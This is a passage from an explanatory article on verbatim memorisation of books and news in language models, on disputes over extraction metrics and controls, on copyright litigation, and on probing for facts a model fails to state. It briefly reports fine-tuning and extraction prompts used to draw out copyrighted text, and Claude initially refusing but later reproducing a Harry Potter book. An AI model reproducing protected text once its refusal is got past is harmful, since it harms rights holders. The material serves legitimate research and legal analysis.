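| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.3% | 90 words | 50.6% | 244 words |

Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well as training on Murakami's. According to the researchers, this is because Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' original training data, while the synthetic stories were not. On this view, training on familiar text helps a model recall other text it memorised during its original training. They cite a related finding from *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) that mixing some of the original training data into fine-tuning revives earlier knowledge, even when the new task is unrelated.

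The large difference in the longest runs is good evidence that real novels brought out more memorised text than synthetic stories did, but weaker evidence about why. Woolf's novels differ from the synthetic stories in many ways besides having been in the original training data. They are more complex and varied, and training on them may make a model more likely to write like a novelist. A fairer comparison would use human-written novels published after the original training ended. If those worked as well as Woolf's, familiarity with the training text could not be the reason. The test with synthetic stories also covers only one book.

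Fine-tuning on synthetic stories brought out some memorised text. DeepSeek's 90-word run of matching text is far too long to be a coincidence, so even training on the task alone, with no real literature, can restore a little recall.

### Why five words are too few

In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (September 2026), A. Feder Cooper, who co-wrote the study of ChatGPT and many of the other extraction studies described so far, disputes the coverage scores. Cooper accepts that fine-tuning can reveal memorised text and that the runs of several hundred words are genuine, but objects to bmc@5, and therefore to the claim that models reproduce 85–90% of a book.

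Extraction studies normally require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. The five-word minimum is less than a seventh of that, and a match can be even shorter because the software splits "don't" into two words. Phrases such as "on the other side of" occur in thousands of books, and a model can write them without having memorised any particular book.

The minimum length matters especially when a model gets many attempts. Suppose a model has never seen a book, but a detailed summary gives it a 50% chance of choosing each next word correctly. Its chance of producing a given run of five words in one output is 0.5⁵, or 1 in 32. The chance of producing the run at least once in 100 outputs is

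$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{32}\right)^{100}\approx 96\%$$

The chance that one output matches a run of 37 words is about 1 in 137 billion, and the chance that at least one of 100 outputs does is about 1 in 1.4 billion. So 100 outputs will almost certainly include the short match but practically never the long one.

The way bmc@5 combines results adds to the problem. The outputs for one book contain about 100 times as much text as the book. If a five-word phrase appears once in those outputs and six times in the book, bmc@5 counts all six places as covered.

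Cooper found that 24 of the 243 results had coverage between 20% and 51% even though the model never produced more than 20 consecutive words of the excerpt it was writing. For one of these, Ali Hazelwood's romance novel *The Love Hypothesis*, GPT-4o's coverage was 42.95% and its longest run was 17 words. Some of that coverage may come from memorised fragments, but the score can't show how much.

The result for synthetic stories raises the same doubt. GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% before any fine-tuning to 19.4% after fine-tuning on the synthetic stories, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. In their abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu and colleagues describe the synthetic result as "near-zero extraction". Cooper replies that 19.4% can't count as near zero in a control if the same score in the main experiment is taken to mean that a model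 has memorised a fifth of a book. The revised abstract of November 2026 no longer calls the result near zero.

### A match that the prompt supplied

A plot summary can also give the model the words it is supposed to remember, as in the earlier example of Frodo and Sam. Removing the stretches shared with the prompt does not always prevent this. Suppose a novel contains this sentence of 13 words:

> Before dawn Marta carried the lantern down to the empty harbour and waited.

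The summary in the prompt reads:

> Marta takes a lantern and, before dawn, goes down to a harbour that is empty, where she waits.

One of the model's 100 outputs includes this sentence:

> It was still dark when Marta carried the lantern down to the empty harbour, her breath white in the air.

The output and the novel share a run of nine words, "Marta carried the lantern down to the empty harbour". The scoring program checks this run for stretches of five words that are also in the summary and finds none, because the longest shared stretch is "down to". All nine words therefore count as memorised, and coverage of the sentence is 69%. But the summary supplied six of the nine words, so the model had to add only "carried" and "the" twice. It could easily do that in 100 attempts, and get the same score, even if it had never seen the novel.

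The program does catch more obvious cases. If the summary said that "Marta carried the lantern down to the shore", the program would remove the first seven words of the match, leaving only "empty harbour". Two words are too few to count, so coverage would be zero.

The real summaries contained, on average, about 20% of an excerpt's content words and 57% of its names. GPT-4o had written them and was instructed to keep the original sentence order. According to Cooper, the released code also included an instruction for the fine-tuned GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order and leave out no detail. The code for Gemini and DeepSeek doesn't seem to include that instruction, which makes the three models' scores harder to compare.

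Leaks can affect other kinds of test too. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, count a text as memorised if a computer search can find a prompt, shorter than the text, that makes the model produce it. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version of this test on Llama 2 13B. They found a 14-token prompt that produced a 17-token text, the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing 100% of the shots you don't take. They also found a 22-token prompt that produced a 23-token remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. That prompt contained several of the remark's main words. Passing this test therefore doesn't show that the model memorised Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

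### Do the added controls answer the objection?

To find out how much of a coverage score is false, a tester would have to run the same procedure on books published after the original training ended, which the model can't have memorised. The fine-tuning, the kind of summaries and the 100 outputs per excerpt would all stay the same. Cooper pointed out that the paper had no such test.

In an appendix to their revised version, Liu and colleagues report two controls. They compared the published text of each of 30 books with the text of three unrelated books, and the average score was 0.90%. They also compared each book with the fine-tuned models' outputs for three unrelated books, and the average was 11.10%. The scores of 35.24% and 48.54% are far higher than both averages, so Liu and colleagues conclude that these scores "reflect genuine memorization".

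The second control answers part of the objection. It measures how often ordinary phrases match by chance when a model writes 100 versions of every excerpt, and it rules out such phrases as the explanation for the whole score. But the outputs came from summaries of a different book, which removes the leak that Cooper describes. In the example above, the control would compare Marta's novel with outputs about other people in other places, so the nine-word match would never occur. Neither control uses a book published after the models' training, so they don't show what score an unmemorised book would get from summaries of its own text. The main objection therefore remains unanswered.

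In another appendix, the researchers checked whether summaries that share more words with an excerpt lead to longer exact matches. They found almost no relationship, with all correlations within 0.09 of zero. This is reassuring about long matches, but the analysis used only the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper's concern is with the many short matches that make up most of the coverage score.

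GPT-4o's score before fine-tuning offers some support for Liu and colleagues. The model averaged only 7.36% coverage even with detailed summaries, so the summaries alone do not produce high coverage. However, chat models tend to write in a rather ornate style, and fine-tuning on novels may make their wording plainer and closer to the book's. Fine-tuning could then increase the number of matches that come from the summaries without restoring any memory.

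Agreement between the models doesn't settle the question either. The three models' scores for the same books were strongly correlated (at least 0.90 for every pair), and the models tended to cover the same words within each book. Shared memorisation would explain this, but so might the summaries. All three models worked from summaries of the same excerpts, and a phrase that is easy for one model to piece together from a summary is probably easy for the others.

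A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing control. Suppose the model has memorised a share *m* of a book, and any word it has not memorised still has a chance *f* of counting as covered. The measured coverage *c* is then

$$c=m+(1-m)f,\qquad\text{so}\qquad m=\frac{c-f}{1-f}$$

| Chance that an unmemorised word is covered | Share memorised if coverage is 48.5% | Share memorised if coverage is 91.9% |
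|---|---|---|
| 11.1%, as in the added control | 42% | 91% |
| 19.4%, as with GPT-4o after synthetic stories | 36% | 90% |
| 40%, close to the score for *The Love Hypothesis* | 14% | 86% |

We don't know which row is right, and the answer probably differs between books, because a novel with a lot of everyday dialogue contains more phrases that a model could write by chance. An average score of 48.5% could mean that the models memorised two-fifths of a typical book, or a seventh. The false-positive rate matters much less for *Coraline*, because even a rate of 40% could not produce most of its high score.

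### What a matched control would look like

As they did for *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues compared *The Hunger Games* with a newer book by the same author, *Sunrise on the Reaping*. This 2025 novel is in the same series and shares some characters. They removed its quotations from Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven". These two novels would also suit the fine-tuning experiment, as long as the model's training ended before the newer one appeared. A summary of either novel would reveal names and events in much the same way, so any large difference in coverage would be good evidence of memorisation.

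A matched test can also come out negative. Llama's training data included *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder and one of the older books tested. Only one passage from it scored higher than the best passage from Finder's new novel, so the researchers found effectively no evidence that the model had memorised the book.

With more than one new book, a tester can also say how surprising a score is. Cooper and colleagues use a formula for single passages that would work for whole books too. If *N* control books go through the same procedure, the *p*-value for the tested book is

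$$\hat{p}=\frac{1+\text{number of control books that score at least as high}}{N+1}$$

Suppose *The Handmaid's Tale* scores 72% and none of 20 comparable new novels reaches that score. Then the *p*-value is 1/21, or about 5%, because if the model had not memorised the book, the book would score highest about one time in 21. With only five new novels, the *p*-value could not be lower than 1/6. The calculation assumes that the new novels resemble the tested one in everything that affects the score, such as genre and the amount of dialogue.

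### Long runs and short ones

The version of Liu and colleagues' paper that Cooper critiqued did not report how much of the coverage came from short matches, but the revised version does. In the tests with Murakami-trained models, 76.6% of the covered words lie in runs of 5 to 9 words, and only 5.6% lie in runs of 50 words or more. Since average coverage is 48.5%, short runs cover about 37% of a typical book and runs of at least 50 words cover about 2.7%. The usual standard counts runs as short as about 37 words, so 2.7% slightly understates the coverage that meets it, but most of the average coverage clearly comes from much shorter matches.

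The average hides large differences between books. For *Coraline* and GPT-4o, long runs alone cover 68.9% of the book. The results for individual books show the same contrast:

| Book, with GPT-4o | Coverage | Longest run in one output | Separate runs of more than 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *Twilight* | 85.9% | 462 words | 899 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
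| *The Love Hypothesis* | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Beach Read* | 38.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *Human Acts* | 25.4% | 15 words | 0 |

The paper also gives the longest "memorized block" for each book, which is easy to mistake for the longest run. For *The Hunger Games* and GPT-4o, this block is 3,761 words long and combines overlapping matches from many outputs. Some of those matches may be only a few words long, and GPT-4o never wrote the whole block in one piece.

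The long runs are strong evidence that the models had memorised parts of these books before fine-tuning. A model could not produce 467 consecutive words in the right order from a summary of a few hundred words, and fine-tuning on Murakami's novels could not have taught it the text of *The Hunger Games*. Cooper agrees that piecing words together from the summary can't explain runs of 200 words or more.

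Many of the runs of more than 20 words also came from excerpts that the prompt did not summarise (39.9% for GPT-4o, 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek). These excerpts were often similar in subject to the one summarised. The summary may have triggered recall of them, but it is unlikely to have supplied their wording, because it didn't describe them.

The source of the passages is less certain. Liu and colleagues searched two very large collections of web pages for the 50 longest runs from each book. About 90% of these runs had no exact copy, but when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, only about 13% of runs of more than 150 words were missing. The models could therefore have memorised many of the passages from websites that reproduce parts of the books. Books with more Goodreads ratings also had higher coverage, which is consistent with training on either these websites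 or whole books. The passages missing from both collections are better evidence that the developers trained on whole books, though the two collections do not cover the entire web. Of the 81 books, 80 were available in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection.

The claim that models reproduce 85–90% of a book is still in dispute. It describes the three highest of 243 results, and no matched control shows how much of the coverage is false. The runs of accepted length support a figure closer to 69% for *Coraline*, which is still most of the book, but they don't support any claim of extraction for a book such as *The Love Hypothesis*.

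Even if the coverage is accurate, that doesn't mean a user could read the book. The matching words are scattered through about 100 times as much text, in no reliable order, and only someone with a copy can pick them out. The summaries in the prompts also came from the book. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o outputs alone cost about $11,500, or roughly $140 for each of the 81 books.

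## Does the law care how hard a memorised text is to extract?

In September 2026, OpenAI told a federal court in New York that ChatGPT almost never repeats the news articles in its training data. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), its expert found 24 word-for-word copies in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, a rate of 0.00012%. Ahmed and colleagues had already got Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out most of a Harry Potter book. These results concern different companies, but both could be true of one system, because OpenAI measured how often ordinary users receive copied text, while Ahmed and colleagues tested whether anyone can obtain it at all.

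Leaving aside copies that nobody asked for, the rate per conversation is

$$r = q \times s$$

where *q* is the share of conversations in which someone tries to get a protected text and *s* is the share of those attempts that succeed. Suppose one conversation in a million asks for a certain novel, and every such request produces the whole book. Then *r* is 0.0001%. It would also be 0.0001% if one conversation in ten asked for the novel and only one request in 100,000 worked. In the first case, anyone who wants the book can have it, and in the second, hardly anyone can.

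At a rate of 0.00012%, ten billion conversations would still contain 12,000 copied passages. A random sample can also miss extraction entirely. If 100 of those ten billion conversations reproduced a whole novel, a sample of 20 million would have an 82% chance of including none of them.

### Is a model that has memorised a book a copy of the book?

The measurement that matters depends on the legal question. Copyright law restricts who may make and distribute copies, so a court may have to decide whether a model's weights are a copy. A US court can then excuse the copying as fair use, depending partly on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original.

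Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorised a work is a copy of it. US law defines a copy as a physical object from which people can perceive or reproduce a work, directly or with the help of a machine. A compressed file on a disk meets that definition even though nobody can read it without software. They say a model differs from a video recorder, which can copy any film but contains none, because a model that has memorised a novel contains the text before any user types a prompt. If they are right, refusals and filters make no difference to whether a copy exists, and a company that lets people download the weights may be distributing copies of the novel, though fair use could still excuse it.

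Lemley and Cooper doubt that courts will go that far. They find the statute largely unhelpful and predict that courts will treat a model as containing a copy only if extracting the work is straightforward. The best argument for such a limit is that some limit is necessary, because unrestricted sampling could in principle produce any text. A rule that counted every possible output would make every model a copy of every book. But Lemley and Cooper call the likely result unsatisfying as policy and suggest changes to the law. Cooper also co-wrote the essay with Grimmelmann. Lemley discloses having represented the defendants in several AI copyright cases, including Meta and Anthropic, and reports having no clients as of July 2026.

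Under their test, the legal outcome would depend on the elicitation gap. Llama 3.1 70B appears to have memorised far more of *The Da Vinci Code* than is likely to appear within 100,000 tries, and a court might not consider extraction that takes that many tries straightforward. Courts would also have to decide which extraction methods count. A judge could find it straightforward to extract the Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which complied at once, but not from Claude, which refused at first, even though Claude went on to reproduce more of the book.

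Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, addresses fair use rather than whether a copy exists. He argues that courts should judge a model by its outputs under realistic conditions (Sag 2026, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*). An amicus brief is advice from someone outside the case, and Judge Sidney Stein accepted 56 of them in the OpenAI litigation (Hendrix 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). Sag relies on two decades of rulings that allowed search engines, plagiarism detectors and similar tools to copy whole works internally because the copying did not deliver the authors' expression to a new audience. On this reasoning, a developer should not lose a fair-use defence because a researcher with a copy of the book and thousands of prompts can get the model to repeat it.

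Sag declares no direct interest in the outcome and formally supports neither side, though the brief argues that OpenAI's training was highly transformative, which is the company's main defence. The brief's test is also harder to apply to models that anyone can download, because there are no company logs of how people use them, and users can choose their own sampling settings and run the models without an output filter.

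### What evidence did the courts have?

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. It showed that ChatGPT produced them largely word for word in response to simple prompts. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that the outputs infringed copyright too. The court inferred from the outputs that the weights encoded the lyrics, because the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. The judgment was open to appeal when issued. Because extraction was so easy, the case doesn't show what the court would have decided if extracting the lyrics had taken 100,000 tries.

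The High Court in London reached the opposite result the same month in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs during the trial, but it still argued that a model could be an "infringing copy" simply because making it had involved copying. The judge disagreed, and Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. But because Getty did not argue that the weights stored its photographs, the court did not have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a particular photograph contains a copy of it.

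In the United States, two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that the model had retained copies of the plaintiffs' books. The plaintiffs did not claim that any infringing text had reached users, and Anthropic had filters to prevent it. So extraction was not in dispute, and memorisation alone did not defeat the fair-use defence. The ruling did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books, and the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case before an appeals court reviewed the fair-use decision.

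In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the evidence about extraction favoured Meta. Even with prompts designed to make Llama repeat its training data, Meta's expert got no more than about 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on training and rejected a claim that the model itself was an infringing "derivative work", meaning a work based on another. A separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated books remained open after the ruling.

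The lead plaintiff was Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, the novel that Llama 3.1 70B also failed to reproduce in later tests. The same model reproduced much more of Harry Potter, so the evidence might have looked very different if J.K. Rowling had sued.

None of the American rulings settles whether a model is a copy of a work it has memorised, and Lemley and Cooper say US courts have not yet confronted that question.

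### Where the 0.00012% comes from

The 20 million conversations came from the consumer version of ChatGPT. The news publishers, led by the *New York Times*, had asked for 120 million and accepted OpenAI's proposal of 20 million as a first step. A group of authors is suing in the same consolidated litigation, and there OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a separate brief with the same title, gives figures for 212 books:

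| Who searched, and for what | Conversations | Copies found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert, news articles | 20 million | 24 | 0.00012% |
| OpenAI's expert, books | 20 million | 14 | 0.00007% |
| The authors' side, books | 108 million | 31 | 0.00003% |

By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. The longest word-for-word copies from news articles that OpenAI mentions are 29 and 43 words long, and 12 of the 14 copies from books had 32 words or fewer. Many of these copies would be too short to count in most extraction studies.

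The two sides mainly disagree about whether the conversations are a fair sample. In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions* (2026), filed in July, The New York Times and the other publishers accuse OpenAI of deleting billions of conversations after the first lawsuit and of replacing about a tenth of those selected for the sample. OpenAI first delivered the sample with 19 billion redactions, and the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, called it "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say this version still hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes copies harder to find. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

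OpenAI had argued a year earlier that the small number of conversations it had deleted could not help the publishers much, because it was keeping tens of billions of others. A May 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig* (2025), records this argument. The request for sanctions was still pending in September, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*.

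Copying would probably still have been rare if only the replaced conversations had been included. Even if the missing two million had contained copies ten times as often as the rest, the rate would only have roughly doubled, to 0.00023%. It is harder to say what the other deletions and the redactions concealed. But the true rate would have to be more than 80 times the reported one to reach even 0.01%, so copied articles are probably rare in ordinary use.

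The publishers also say that the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web. That shortage matters for some of their claims but not for memorisation. As Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining regurgitation*, text copied from a page the system has just fetched looks the same as memorised text, even if the model never memorised it.

The low rate also reflects more than what the weights contain. OpenAI's brief on the books describes training its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and filtering outputs for passages that the models were especially likely to repeat. In March 2026, Judge Wang ordered the company to hand over 88 million conversations from before it had such a filter, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The authors' 108 million conversations appear to be these plus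 the original 20 million. Copies were no more common in this larger set, which suggests that the filter is not the main reason they are rare. The comparison is rough because the two sides may have counted copies differently.

### When experts tried to extract the texts

Both sides also ran tests of what the models could reproduce. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. The models reproduced an average of 2.3% of the text of 19 articles when given over 9,400 prompts designed to force copying. That is an elicitation gap of about 2.3 percentage points, although the two tests used different articles.

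Experts for some of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts, including on models not open to the public. According to OpenAI, the experts got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' articles, with an average of less than 4.4% of the text of each. The percentages are small, but the *Times* alone is suing over about six million articles, and 2.6% of six million is 156,000.

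For the books, the authors' expert used more than 5.3 million prompts, nearly all of which gave the model a passage to continue. The longest continuous copy was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the novel, but that figure doesn't show how much of the book the expert recovered in total.

These results come from OpenAI's description of its opponents' evidence. The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) has a section on how the models reproduce books for users, but the public version blacks out almost all of it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI has sought the prompts used to produce an exhibit of copied articles in the *Times*'s complaint. The prompts matter because a copy is much stronger evidence against OpenAI if the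 prompt was a headline than if it was half the article.

A court has given weight to the difficulty of extraction before. OpenAI compares its results with the Google Books case, in which the authors' researchers recovered 16% of a book's text from the short snippets in Google's search results. The federal appeals court for New York still found fair use in 2015, partly because the snippets were small and scattered and took great effort to collect. Judge Stein has to follow that court's decisions. The comparison helps OpenAI if extraction yields a few per cent of an article, but it would count against the company if someone showed that a short request to ChatGPT produced most of a novel in order.

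Ordinary use also matters to the fair-use question. Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce even conversations with no copied text because, as the National Law Review explains, they bear on how ChatGPT affects the market for the original works. Both sides have finished their written arguments on fair use, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026), and as of late November the court had not scheduled a hearing.

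## Can a model hold facts that it fails to state?

Copyright cases depend on the exact wording of a text, but people mostly ask language models for facts, which can be worded in many ways. A model may reproduce a sentence word for word and still fail to answer a simple question about its content. The wrong answer alone doesn't show whether the model never learned the fact or learned it in a form that the question doesn't elicit.

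### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this by creating a six-sentence biography for each of 100,000 invented people. Each biography stated the person's birth date, birth city, university, main subject, employer and place of work. They chose these details almost entirely at random, so a model could learn them only from the biographies.

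They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then fine-tuned the models on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", along with the answers. Finally, they asked the models the same kinds of question about the other half.

The models had memorised the biographies almost perfectly. Given the text so far, they predicted the start of each detail with over 99% accuracy. But they answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half correctly. Accuracy was highest for birth dates, which always came straight after the name, at 33%, and averaged about 5% for the other five details. A model more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, also failed.

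More varied training text solved the problem:

| Training text for each person | Correct answers about the second half |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies with different wording | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies with different wording and order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each detail from the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. If the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifier's accuracy in predicting the employer was about 2%, close to guessing, from the person's name until the words immediately before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. If the model had trained on five varied biographies per person, the classifier's accuracy was almost 100% as soon as the model had processed the person's name.

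The first kind of model had associated the employer with the whole passage before it, so a question containing only the person's name didn't prompt the model to recall it. A tester could probably still get the employer by giving the model the opening of the biography and letting it recite the rest. Fine-tuning can make a chat model reproduce passages of novels that it otherwise wouldn't, but here it failed to bring out facts that a plain prefix probably would.

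The order of training mattered too. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about the first half of the people into the original training, the model answered questions about the second half with 86.6% accuracy, even with only one biography per person. Fine-tuning on the same kind of questions after the original training did not achieve this.

Models trained on the web probably do better than the 9.7% suggests. Many pages describe the same famous person in different words, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one. But obscure facts that appear in a single wording may still be hard to elicit. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which uses an adapted version of the same dataset, describes varied text as crucial for learning facts rather than memorising sentences.

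### Facts that work in only one direction

Even varied wording may not help if every version states the fact in the same order. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In 30 of the facts the name came first, and in another 30 the description came first. The model trained on 30 wordings of each, all in the same order. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions:

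| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the researchers gave the model a description, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the same dataset, so repeated sampling would not have closed this gap.

GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that appears in the prompt, so the problem isn't an inability to reverse statements. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the weights so that A predicts B, and that nothing in this process rewards predicting A from B.

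The researchers found a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name the parents of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When the researchers gave it the parent from each of these pairs and asked for the child, it succeeded in only 33% of cases, even though one right answer in ten tries was enough. It therefore failed on two-thirds of the facts that it had already stated in the other direction.

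These results are less certain than those for the invented facts because the researchers didn't know what GPT-4 was trained on. A different prompt might also have worked better, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving information about private individuals. But base models from Meta's Llama family, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

One of the pairs was the actor Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. A tester who asked only for the name of Pfeiffer's son would conclude that GPT-4 had not learned the fact. Asking who Cruise's mother is works, but that question contains the name the tester is looking for. A tester who didn't know the name could go through a long list of celebrities, asking who each one's mother is, until GPT-4 answered with Pfeiffer's name.

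The strength of the effect depends on how the model was trained. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill gaps in a text as well as to continue it, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, with names left intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. The researchers argue that ordinary training on trillions of tokens doesn't remove the problem, because many facts are too rare.

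### Measuring knowledge that the answers don't show

In these experiments, the researchers could find a prompt or a direction that worked. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for facts that a model encodes even though none of its answers contains them. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions each, on who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which record label represents a musician. For each question, they took five steps:

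1. Collect one answer by greedy decoding and 1,000 by sampling.
2. Have another model mark each answer as right or wrong, and add the true answer if the model never produced it.
3. Score every answer using the model's output probabilities. One score is the probability of generating the answer, and another is the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked to check it.
4. Score every answer again with a simple classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether the answer is right.
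5. Compare every right answer with every wrong one, and work out how often the right one has the higher score.

The result for each way of scoring is

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

One question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%, and none of the 1,000 samples was "Volvo Buses", the answer in the dataset. The two right answers and four wrong ones made eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of generating them ordered three pairs correctly, asking the model to check the answers ordered five correctly, and the classifier ordered all eight correctly.

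Across all the questions, *K* was on average 40% higher with the classifier than with the best output score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In about 9% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right, but the classifier still ranked the true answer above every wrong one. Under a slightly stricter definition, the figure was 7.2%.

The 40% is not an elicitation gap, because ranking a list of answers is easier than producing one. Gekhman and colleagues came closer to measuring one by having the classifier pick the best of the 1,000 samples. Accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. It would have been 32.0% if the list had always included the true answer, but adding it would mean giving the model the answer.

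### Does the classifier learn the answers itself?

A classifier has to be trained, so it might learn facts from its training questions instead of detecting them in the model. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed every test question from the classifier's training data. For questions about marriage, they also made sure that no training question was the reverse of a test question. Doubling the number of training questions from 1,000 to 2,000 hardly changed the results, which suggests that the classifier wasn't learning facts from them.

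It could still have learned which answers are right more often, since a few big record labels, for example, represent many musicians. But the difference also appeared for marriages, where the same name is rarely the answer twice. Luck is not a good explanation either, because the models gave an average of more than 200 wrong answers per marriage question, so a random ranking would put the true name first less than 1% of the time.

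The classifier may be responding to the form of an answer rather than to its truth. In the 9% of cases, the true answer came from a database, while every wrong answer came from the model. The classifier had also been trained on right answers produced by greedy decoding and wrong ones produced by very random sampling. If right answers tend to be more complete or more neatly written, the classifier could rank them first even if the weights held no trace of the fact. A negative control would be to run the same procedure on marriages that took place after the model's training ended, but the researchers do not report such a test.

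The concern is greater for numbers. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear formula applied to a model's activations often estimated economic statistics better than the model's written answers did, in models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The formula needed only a few dozen examples, and it could work without any examples of the statistic being estimated. But economic statistics are related to one another, so the formula may have estimated a region's unemployment rate from other things the model had learned about the region.

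### How much is already in the output probabilities?

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. But a classifier applied to its activations ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 96% of the time.

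Most of this information was also in the output probabilities. "Yes" was always more probable than "no", but its lead was usually larger for valid conclusions, and ranking conclusions by that lead worked 89% of the time. When the researchers required a larger lead before counting an answer as yes, accuracy rose to 81%. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy about as much. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the classifier's advantage over the output probabilities had almost disappeared.

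A badly placed cut-off between yes and no can't explain the 40% difference in *Inside-Out*, because *K* depends only on the order of the answers to one question, and moving the cut-off doesn't change that order. Another of Villuri and colleagues' results is harder to dismiss. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as the activations did. The answers in *Inside-Out* are mostly just names, so they have fewer such features, but they still have some.

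Other 2026 studies also found that activations add little. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined them with information from the output to predict which answers were wrong. This improved predictions by between 0.0016 and 0.0596 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations improved accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points over simple facts about the question, which was within the noise.

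*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) compared classifiers trained on a model's own activations with classifiers trained on another model's. On standard tests, both predicted about equally well whether the first model would answer correctly, so classifiers of this kind may mostly detect how hard a question is. Question difficulty can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, which compares answers to the same question. But *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2026) concludes that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, so some false answers produce activations much like those of true ones.

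*Inside-Out* provides fairly good evidence that models hold facts they fail to state, but the size of the effect is uncertain without a negative control. The models were also small by current standards.

### Secrets that researchers trained in

None of these studies could confirm that a particular fact was in the weights. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) put the facts there themselves by fine-tuning 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo. Each copy learned to give hints about one secret word, such as "smile", without ever writing it. The fine-tuning data did not contain the word, so each copy could learn it only from the hints in that data.

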